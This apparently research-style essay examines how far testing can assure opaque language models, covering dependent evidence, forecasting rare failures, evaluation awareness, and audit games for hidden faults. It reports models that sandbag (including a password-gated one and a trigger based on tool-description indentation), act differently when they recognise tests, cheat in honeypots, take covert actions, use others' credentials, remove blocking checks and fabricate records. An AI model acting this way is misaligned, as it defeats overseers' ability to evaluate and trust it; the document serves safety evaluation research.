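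An assessor might reasonably believe that a small program with a simple job and a formal proof of correctness has no faults, but not that a large language model has none, since it will certainly make some mistakes. The assessor could still believe that the model has no backdoor, or no tendency to sabotage its user's work, because it might lack those particular faults entirely. The most confidence that testing can give in an opaque model is therefore higher for a claim about one particular fault than for a claim about failures of every kind. The assessor still has to give a reason for thinking that the fault may be entirely absent, and inspecting the model would be an obvious way to find one.

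### When supportive evidence lowers confidence

A developer who can't offer inspection may offer several kinds of evidence instead. If two kinds each leave a 10% doubt, the developer can multiply the doubts together and claim 99% confidence only if the reasons for doubt are unrelated.

Littlewood and Wright studied a safety system with two lines of evidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Engineers have tested it 4,602 times without a failure, and they have proved that it conforms to its specification, the document that states what it should do. The specification might be wrong, in which case the proof is about the wrong behaviour. The oracle, the rule that testers use to tell a pass from a failure, might also be wrong, so that some of the passes were failures. The two errors may well occur together, because the same misunderstanding of what the system should do could have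 misled both the testers and the people who wrote the specification.

In one of their examples, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being right, with some tendency to be wrong together. The proof alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the tests alone leave 7.4%. Together they leave 6.2%, so adding the proof to the tests reduces the doubt by only 1.2 percentage points. Multiplying the two separate doubts would wrongly give 0.9%.

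In a further example, engineers make no mistakes in the proof itself, but the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The doubt then depends heavily on shared errors. With the same evidence, it is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

Stronger dependence can make a successful proof reduce confidence. Suppose, in the first example, that the specification and the oracle are always right together or wrong together. Littlewood and Wright's formula then gives a doubt of 8.8% with the tests alone and 10.4% with both the tests and the proof. This happens because they cautiously assume that any system will pass a check against a wrong specification, whereas even a perfect system has a 10% chance of failing a check against a correct one. Passing is therefore slightly more likely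 when the specification is wrong. Here a pass raises the probability of a wrong specification from 30% to 35%, and since the oracle would be wrong too, the clean tests become less convincing.

This reversal requires an extreme degree of dependence, and Littlewood and Wright don't claim that it happens when real experts judge real systems. They also describe a fairly plausible case in which a second line of evidence cuts the doubt to a third, but even that is a much smaller reduction than multiplying the doubts together would suggest.

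An AI developer could easily make the results of several test suites depend on each other by using one language model to grade them all. If the grader doesn't recognise a subtle kind of sabotage, an opaque model that commits it will pass every suite, and the agreement between suites will be weak evidence against sabotage. Having people grade one suite would probably add more confidence than adding another suite marked by the same grader.

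Ross's suggestion for opaque AI, to build several independent models and check whether they agree, has a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams for the same task fail together more often than they would by chance. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program gets an input wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong too. Language models trained on much the same text would presumably share even more of their mistakes.

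### Getting more from each test

Evaluators can reduce the number of tests they need by choosing them more cleverly, but this requires further assumptions. One option is adversarial search, in which people or other models look for inputs that make the model fail. Finding one such input proves that the fault exists, and a good search can quickly find faults that random tests would miss for years.

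A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because it doesn't directly measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. Evaluators can calibrate the search by planting faults in other models and counting how many it finds. If it finds 10 out of 11, and B's possible fault is as easy to find as the planted ones, a clean search cuts B's odds of a fault by a factor of 11, which is enough to match the confidence in A. Achieving the same reduction with random tests would take 2,400 tests for a fault that shows once in 1,000 uses, or 2.4 million for one that shows once in a million.

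Testing a search on planted faults is probably the way to compensate for a model being hard to interpret that takes the least effort, but it only works if the planted faults resemble the real one. Repeating the search doesn't multiply the benefit, since a second run will tend to miss whatever the first one missed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn that a search can also find failures so rare that no user would encounter them, and can miss real ones by attacking the model in the wrong way.

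Importance sampling, the method that worked best in Wu and Hilton's experiments, tests risky inputs more often and then corrects for this, so the results still apply to real use. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a version for machines such as cars and drones. The evaluator first trains a statistical model to estimate where safe conditions become unsafe. The evaluator then runs many tests near that boundary, but keeps some for ordinary conditions in case the statistical model is wrong. Finally, the evaluator weights each result by how likely the situation is in normal operation and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate, for example at 99.9% confidence.

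DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, tried this method on simulations of a car following another car and a drone holding its height. In both simulations, the method gave less variable estimates and tighter limits than random testing. The results depend on how faithful the simulator is and on whether the evaluator knows what normal operation looks like.

Suppose a model fails only on questions about drug interactions, which make up 1 in 1,000 requests, and it fails on 1 in 100 of those. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so an evaluator who ran 10,000 random tests would probably see no failures. If 5,000 of the tests were about drug interactions, the evaluator would see around 50 failures and could estimate the overall rate quite well. But if the other 5,000 tests produced no failures, they would support only the claim that the model fails on fewer than about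 1 in 1,700 of all other requests. Targeting reduces the number of tests needed only where the evaluator already suspects a problem, and inspecting the model is one way to find out where to look.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to use a few hundred or a thousand prompts to predict what a model would do over tens of thousands. A single attempt at a prompt gives little information, because a model that refuses a harmful request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts at the same prompt, or once in 100 attempts at a different one. Jones and colleagues call this rate the prompt's elicitation probability.

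Small probabilities can add up. If each of 10,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who tries each prompt once has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

The method extrapolates from the most dangerous prompts in the sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *q* into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *q*),

and take the ten highest. Statistical theory predicts that, under fairly general conditions, the highest scores will follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above *ψ* is close to a straight line, *aψ* + *b*, once *ψ* is high enough. They fit the line to the ten scores. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, they set the fraction to 1/*n*, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

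For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically succeeds once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6 and −4, so the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 should then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could predict the danger before any test had produced a harmful answer.

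Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error across all sample sizes was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so the forecasts that missed must have missed badly. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

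These forecasts mostly concerned the probability of one specific harmful text, which a developer can calculate in a single pass through the model. An outsider who sees only finished answers would have to submit each prompt many times, so restricted access makes even this kind of testing more work. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts this way, and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

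Jones and colleagues also applied the method to misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They gave a model instructions for many jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about what it would do. Where no instruction in the sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, their forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in more open-ended situations.

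The largest extrapolation in these experiments was about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they couldn't check this without running that many. They also assume that test prompts come from the same source as real ones, whereas attackers adapt to the model and users find new purposes for it.

For a hidden fault, the more serious assumption is that danger rises smoothly from ordinary prompts to the worst ones. This is true of a model that occasionally gives a harmful answer, but not of one with a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase. A prompt that nearly contains the phrase may be no more dangerous than any other, so the ten highest scores would give no hint of the backdoor. The forecast would fail in the same way for a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

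## What happens when a model can tell it is being tested

The clean-test arithmetic relies on a faulty model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. Many current models can often tell tests from real use, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would. It might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, for instance to hide a dangerous skill. In either case, an evaluator could build up a long record of clean tests and learn little from it.

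### A floor under the risk

Suppose a faulty model has a probability *h* of behaving well in every test, however many tests the evaluators run. Otherwise it shows its fault in a fraction *p* of tests, as before. After *n* clean tests, the odds of a fault are

starting odds × [*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

The second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first stays the same. Clean tests can therefore never reduce the odds of a fault below *h* times their starting value.

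The opaque Model B starts with odds of 1 to 9. If *h* is 20%, its odds can't fall below 0.2 to 9, a risk of about 2.2%. The inspected Model A had a risk of 1% before anyone tested it. The table again assumes a fault that shows in 1 test in 1,000 when the model isn't hiding it.

| Clean tests | Risk for B if *h* = 0 | Risk for B if *h* = 20% | Risk for A if *h* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
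| 1,000 | 3.9% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.07% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Extra tests can bring B's odds down to A's starting odds only if *h* is below 1/11, or about 9.1%, because B's odds start 11 times higher. The number of tests needed rises steeply near that threshold, from about 2,400 if *h* is zero to 3,100 if it is 5% and 6,900 if it is 9%.

If evaluators test A too, and a faulty A would hide equally often, B's odds of being faulty stay 11 times A's at the limit. Testing can then give 99.9% confidence in A if *h* is below 9.9%, but in B only if *h* is below 0.9%.

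Extra tests can still help when a model recognises most of them. If it had a separate 90% chance of recognising each test, it would fail to recognise about a tenth of them, so evaluators would need ten times as many. The floor appears when the model would pass every test, however many were run, perhaps because the tests share a feature that gives them away, or because the model misbehaves only when it is sure that it is in real use. Such a cautious model would pass up many chances to do harm, but a single chance is enough for some kinds of harm.

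### How well models recognise tests

According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues built the first benchmark devoted to this ability in 2025. Their benchmark contains 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and nine leading models had to classify each transcript as a test or real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The highest score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

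Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, many of them from tests that developers now use before release. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each family of closed models scored highest. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the question. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked where they came from.

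These scores are probably an upper limit on what a model would notice without a prompt. But they depend on the model answering honestly, and a model that wanted to hide its awareness could pretend not to know. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption.

Models also suggest, unprompted, that they might be in a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), written for OpenAI with Apollo Research, reports that this became more common while o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was being trained only to improve its abilities, before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no alignment tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

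More recently, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voices such awareness significantly more often than the company's earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the firm Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Apollo Research cites an analysis in which Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Mythos Preview. The model voiced awareness of being tested in 0.8% of cases, but its internal states showed unvoiced awareness in 6.5%, so an evaluator who read only the reasoning text would have missed most of the cases where the model was aware.

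### Whether recognition changes behaviour

None of these rates estimates *h*, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It cites one study in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently, and another in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. During o3's training, voiced awareness of being tested rose tenfold, while the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

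To find out whether awareness of being tested causes better behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and nothing else. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this by editing o3's reasoning and measuring how often it took covert actions, meaning that it secretly broke its instructions or deceived someone. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

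Evaluators relying on these tests would therefore underestimate how often o3 misbehaves, but they would almost certainly find out that it does. A model that misbehaves in 13.2% of tests has less than a 1% chance of passing 33 in a row.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57.0% to 83.7% of the tests, the models voiced a belief that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

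The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its materials. Hsu and Arnesen also found experimentally that just telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference to their success rates, but naming a right or wrong objective changed the rates substantially. The tests only approximately matched the real cases, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

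A newer model from another company did react to a general statement. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a "honeypot", a test that tempts a model to cheat. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. Since the line also hints at what the evaluators are measuring, the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's explanation reasonably well.

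peralice calls these findings very tentative, after only a couple of days' work. They are still worrying for anyone who relies on honeypots. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of them, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws.

How much a model reacts also depends on the behaviour in question. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which researchers in India gave ten mostly older models a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy or autonomy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might be monitoring their answers. The average increase ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. About a quarter of the variation came from the pairing of model and value, although differences in wording may account for some of that.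 An evaluator who has measured *h* for one fault therefore can't assume that it applies to another.

Developers rarely report the figure an evaluator would need. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card omits the direction and size of the changes. The audit was too lenient if awareness made the model more cautious in all of those transcripts, but too harsh if it made the model careless because nothing was at stake.

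Sandbagging mainly threatens claims about what a model can't do. In one test, evaluators let o3 learn that a high score would stop its deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that misaligned behaviour in this test rose from 1.7% of samples at the end of capability training to 10.8% in the released model. A safety margin protects only against underperformance smaller than the margin. Even with the stricter 40% limit in the earlier chemistry example, a model capable of scoring 90% could pass by deliberately scoring 30%.

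### What a clean result is worth

Developers often respond to hidden faults with tougher red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to provoke a failure. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that this doesn't solve the problem, because tests that cover more inputs may still contain cues that distinguish them from real use. A model that detects these cues can behave well in tests and differently in use, and its test record will look the same as that of a model that behaves well everywhere. The absence of failures is then no longer strong evidence of safety.

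A clean search can be much weaker evidence if the model can recognise the search. The search described earlier finds 10 out of 11 planted faults, so finding nothing in B would cut the odds that B has a fault by a factor of 11. But suppose the planted faults were in models that couldn't recognise the search, and a faulty B has a 20% chance of recognising it and hiding the fault. A faulty B would then escape detection about 27% of the time, so a clean search would cut the odds by a factor of less than 4.

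Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in use can diverge. Let *I* be the amount of information, in units called nats, that an interaction gives the model about whether it is in a test, and let *L* be the greatest possible harm from an action. If an action counts as equally harmful in both settings, the average harm in tests and in use can differ by at most

*L*√(2*I*).

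If tests and real use are equally common, and the model's only cue is right 60% of the time, the harm can differ between them by up to 20% of *L*. If the cue is right 90% of the time, the limit is 86%. Keeping the difference below 1 in 10,000 would take tests so realistic that the cue is right no more than about 50.005% of the time.

This is a worst case, because it assumes that the model exploits every available cue. A model with no motive to behave differently will behave the same however obvious the test is. Santos-Grueiro also concedes that nobody can generally calculate *I* for long interactions. The formula is more useful as a warning that small cues matter when the claim is about rare failures.

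*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. In this report's terms, the evaluator couldn't rule out an *h* close to 1, at which clean tests barely change the odds.

Evaluators who want to use extra tests on B could try to show that *h* is below 1/11. They might plant faults in models that can recognise tests, then count how many of those models pass. If the tests caught every one, 32 such models would be enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 11 escape detection. Building 32 models might be affordable, but showing that they hide their faults as skilfully as B would is much harder.

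### Making tests more like real use

A model can recognise a test only if the test contains cues, but a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem. According to Infobae's summary of the company's experience, stronger models more easily notice synthetic data, inconsistent responses from tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular action.

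Developers can base tests on real failures. After incidents with a model that worked on tasks for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests, because it wanted tests to match the length and variety of real work. It found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is good evidence that the tests reflected how the model behaves in use, but only for failures that someone had already noticed.

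Evaluators can make a test more realistic by replaying a real task. They take an anonymised record of a conversation and let the new model continue from some point in it, so the request is genuine. But if the model does something the original model didn't, such as opening a different file, the record contains no response to that action, and the evaluator has to simulate one. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a model can spot inconsistencies in these simulated responses.

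The older part of a conversation can also affect whether a model judges it to be a test. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations and then judge whether the results came from a test. The models judged conversations that began with a Claude model to be more like real use than those that began with GPT or Gemini models, whichever model had rewritten the ending. They found no sign that rewriting more messages steadily reduced this effect.

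Evaluators can avoid simulation by monitoring real use, but only once the model is deployed. They also need records of that use, which outside auditors usually don't have. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real work because OpenAI had the records.

### Measuring and suppressing awareness from inside

An evaluator with white-box access can look for signs of awareness directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, could separate test prompts from real ones in six models. At each model's best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. An evaluator can use such a probe to identify which tests the model probably recognised, but not to determine whether the model acted on that recognition.

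An evaluator can also suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested and run the test again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations during a test, which made it behave as it did with real users. This is the strongest kind of evidence for the method, because the researchers already knew what behaviour the test should reveal.

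Suppression doesn't always work so well. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) combined suppression with edits to 200 prompts that small open models readily recognised as tests. On average, the combination changed the models' behaviour on only 70.58% of the prompts.

Results from larger models are also hard to interpret. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports that the model misbehaved moderately more often when Anthropic suppressed one of its representations of being tested. With suppression, it did worse than Opus 4.5 did without it, but still better than Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic took this as some indication that its ordinary tests had been too favourable. But it also suggested, in a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, that wondering whether it is being tested might be part of how the model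 recognises attempts at misuse. In that case, suppression would disable a safeguard that works in real use, and the test would exaggerate the danger.

Santos-Grueiro tried to remove the relevant information during training. A small classifier read the model's last layer and predicted which of two contexts the model was in, while the training pushed the model to do its task and make the classifier wrong. Santos-Grueiro planted three faults in each of two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One fault was writing insecure code only when the prompt gave a particular year. The training suppressed five of the six faults at some strength. It had no effect on the insecure code fault in one model, and all three faults in the other model came back as the strength increased.

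All these methods need access to a model's internals, so they are least available for the most opaque models. Ivanov guesses that Apollo Research didn't have such access when it tested Opus 4.6.

Some of these methods may still work if nobody understands the model's internals. A probe needs activations and labelled examples, but not an explanation of how the network computes its answers. But if a design replaces written reasoning with unreadable internal states, evaluators lose the remarks about being tested that they can currently read. They would then depend entirely on probes and suppression, with less opportunity to check either against what the model writes.

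### Different tests instead of more tests

Like evaluation awareness, any flaw that all the tests share also creates a floor, even if the model can't tell it is being tested. For example, the shared grader described earlier misses the same sabotage in every suite, and a simulator might never produce the conditions that trigger a fault. In each case, *h* is the probability that the shared flaw conceals the fault, and more tests of the same kind won't reduce it.

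Adding a second kind of test can lower B's risk further than repeating the first kind. Suppose a faulty B has a 20% chance of passing each kind, however often evaluators repeat it. If the two chances are independent, a faulty B has a 4% chance of passing both, and B's risk can fall to about 0.4%, well below A's starting 1%. If a faulty B that passes the first kind has a 50% chance of passing the second, its chance of passing both is 10%, and the risk can't fall below 1.1%. If whatever hides the fault from one kind also hides it from the other, the risk stays at 2.2%, the same as with the first kind alone.

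OpenAI combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which AI agents search for failures. According to Infobae, the audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and fabricated records. These methods differ enough that one may well catch what another misses. But if the auditing agents resemble the model they are auditing, they could share some of its blind spots. Evaluators can measure how far the methods share blind spots by planting faults and recording which ones each method misses. If every method misses the same faults, the evaluators need another kind of test.

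## What audits found with and without access to a model's internals

Researchers can measure how good an audit is with an audit game. One group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it with the tools the rules allow. The first group then compares the auditors' verdict with the truth. If auditors who saw only outputs could match auditors with full access by working longer, that would be direct evidence that testing can replace inspection. The main games so far have each tested part of this possibility.

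In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task well, and trained it to conceal this. Three of four teams of auditors found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, later gave AI agents the same challenge and found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data were key to solving it. A developer could offer the search engine for an opaque model too, because using it doesn't require interpreting the model.

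One failure among four teams is too little evidence to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The game also had no fault-free models, so it did not measure how often the same auditors would report a fault in a model that had none.

### Sandbagging models and innocent decoys

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were set up to sandbag, or perform below their ability, and three were not. One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on most tasks unless the prompt began with a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on computer-security puzzles, and only when the description of its software tools was indented by the usual four spaces instead of two.

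The red team gave two of the three innocent models odd habits to confuse the auditors. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. The third, Yew, was a small public model with extra layers that only made it look bigger.

A team of three or four auditors had the models' weights. In the first phase they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using linear probes, but couldn't train the models. In the second they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The table gives the auditors' probability that each model was sandbagging.

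| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The rules required a probability of at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an innocent model, so they probably exaggerated their probabilities, but they were still wrong about which models to suspect. They had an unpadded copy of Yew as a trusted reference, yet found Yew's behaviour suspicious because they expected more from a model of its apparent size.

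Black-box methods failed on Cedar because the red team had trained it to reproduce the weaker model's probabilities for each next token, so its mistakes were the kind a genuinely weak model makes. The auditors also tried prompts that might bring out hidden ability, but these often improved models with no hidden ability at least as much.

The probes did better, indicating deception in Cedar on many tasks, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the result. The auditors had some reason for doubt, since double negatives set off the probes in Baobab and Oak. The probes also raised a false alarm on Maple, which disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later compared Maple's scores with those from a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations.

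In the second phase, the auditors trained models on a single correct solution to a task and looked for a jump in their scores. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tasks, so the auditors changed their minds about it. They ran out of time before trying this on Yew or on Oak's security puzzles. Taylor and colleagues tried it later, and Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. But innocent models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the auditors kept suspecting it.

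Training on a single correct solution restored full performance in every case of sandbagging, including Oak's. An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do could therefore train it this way and measure the result, without deciding whether it had been hiding anything. This requires permission to train the model and someone who can write a correct solution. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the promising methods among the ten tested need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

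The game is good evidence that black-box methods can miss a skilfully hidden weakness, but weaker evidence about how much better white-box methods are. The rules favoured the white-box side, because the red team could train its models to defeat black-box monitoring but not white-box detectors. Taylor and colleagues tried three of the four white-box methods only after everyone knew which models were sandbagging. The game also had only one team of auditors and five models, and someone guessing by coin toss would get at most one model right 19% of the time. In a post about *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the researchers say that one team and ten models, five of them from an easier trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

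### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One version flattered its users, for example, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

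The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it wrote about 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent could always chat with the model. Some of the additional tools needed more than a chat window but no access to internals. In text completion, the model continues text outside the format of a conversation. In user sampling, the model writes what the user might say next. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues tried each tool with the agent writing its own inputs, and again with a second language model producing many varied ones.

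| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with the agent's own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a second model's inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model's inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model's inputs | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. They may have worked because the models had learned to conceal their planted behaviours when answering as an assistant, but less so when writing in another role. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies, and found the bias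 in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted it. No white-box tool helped the agent find this bias.

White-box tools helped with some other models. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when asked about particular laws, and by chatting with it the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into features people can label, the agent succeeded in 8, because some features concerned AI governance and showed it what to ask about. With an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But with each of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

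Honesty steering was harmful because the steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these claims. The agent also used good tools badly, never trying text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it.

This is the best evidence so far against the view that auditors always need access to internals, but the comparison was uneven. The best black-box tools used inputs a second model had tailored to the investigation, while the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle examined activations from the same 50 general prompts every time. A white-box tool with tailored prompts might have done better. Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't include models without a planted behaviour, so the evaluation didn't penalise the agent for making nine wrong guesses.

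### Biases that a model writes down

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports audits of "model organisms", the name researchers use for models with a planted fault. The models were copies of Llama 3.1 8B that answer medical questions, each trained to have one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients.

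They audited the 163 copies in which the bias was strong enough. The auditor, another language model, saw ten of each copy's answers to questions where the bias could show, then had 15 turns to investigate. A third model graded the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. Using a white-box tool took two turns, so examining a copy's internals left fewer turns for questioning it. Few studies count the use of internal access against the auditor's limited effort in this way.

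The usefulness of access to the model's internals depended on the bias. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, which was also the easiest to find overall. The age bias was the hardest to find, and honesty steering lowered its recovery by 0.21, a small loss if that figure is on the five-point scale.

Wang and colleagues then looked at why questioning alone worked for some models. They had trained the models only on which answer to choose, so any reasoning the models wrote came from abilities they already had. Some models mentioned the patient's race, sex or age as a reason for the biased answer, while others gave the same answer without mentioning it. Black-box auditing tended to work better on models that wrote down their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be perfect).

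Wang and colleagues class reading a model's reasoning as a black-box method because it needs no access to activations. But evaluators can also use it to find out how the model reached its answer. Much of the success of their "black-box" audits therefore probably came from a kind of inspection that is impossible with an opaque model that has no readable reasoning. An evaluator couldn't count on the same success with such a model, even by asking many more questions.

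### What more effort bought

In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the agent could use text completion, but when it wrote its own inputs it did no better than by chatting. Having a second model write many different inputs increased the effort without changing the access, and success rose by about 23 percentage points.

Nearly all of the gain was on the easier models. Text completion with a second model's inputs succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

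An evaluator can apply these rates to the opaque Model B, which has a 10% chance of a hidden fault. Suppose an auditor could always tell right guesses from wrong ones, so that a clean audit would be evidence against a fault. If B's fault were as easy to find as those in the first group, a clean audit with the best tool would lower its risk to about 1.5%, close to the inspected Model A's 1%. If it were as hard to find as those in the second group, a clean audit with a typical tool would lower the risk only to about 8%. Black-box auditing could therefore nearly make up for the missing inspection or barely help, and the evaluator wouldn't know beforehand which.

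Auditors can also run several investigations and combine the findings. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with agents that had tools similar to those of the human teams. According to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, a single investigation found the root cause of a model's misbehaviour 10% to 13% of the time, and pooled investigations found it 42% of the time. Four or five independent investigations would reach 42% if someone always recognised a correct answer among them. Ten would reach 65% to 75%. If Anthropic pooled more than about five, either the investigations tended to miss the same things or the pooling lost some correct answers.

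Pooling roughly quadrupled Anthropic's success rate, but the agents had the same access throughout, so the result is evidence that effort helps but doesn't show that it can replace access. Bricken and colleagues report that another of Anthropic's agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel.

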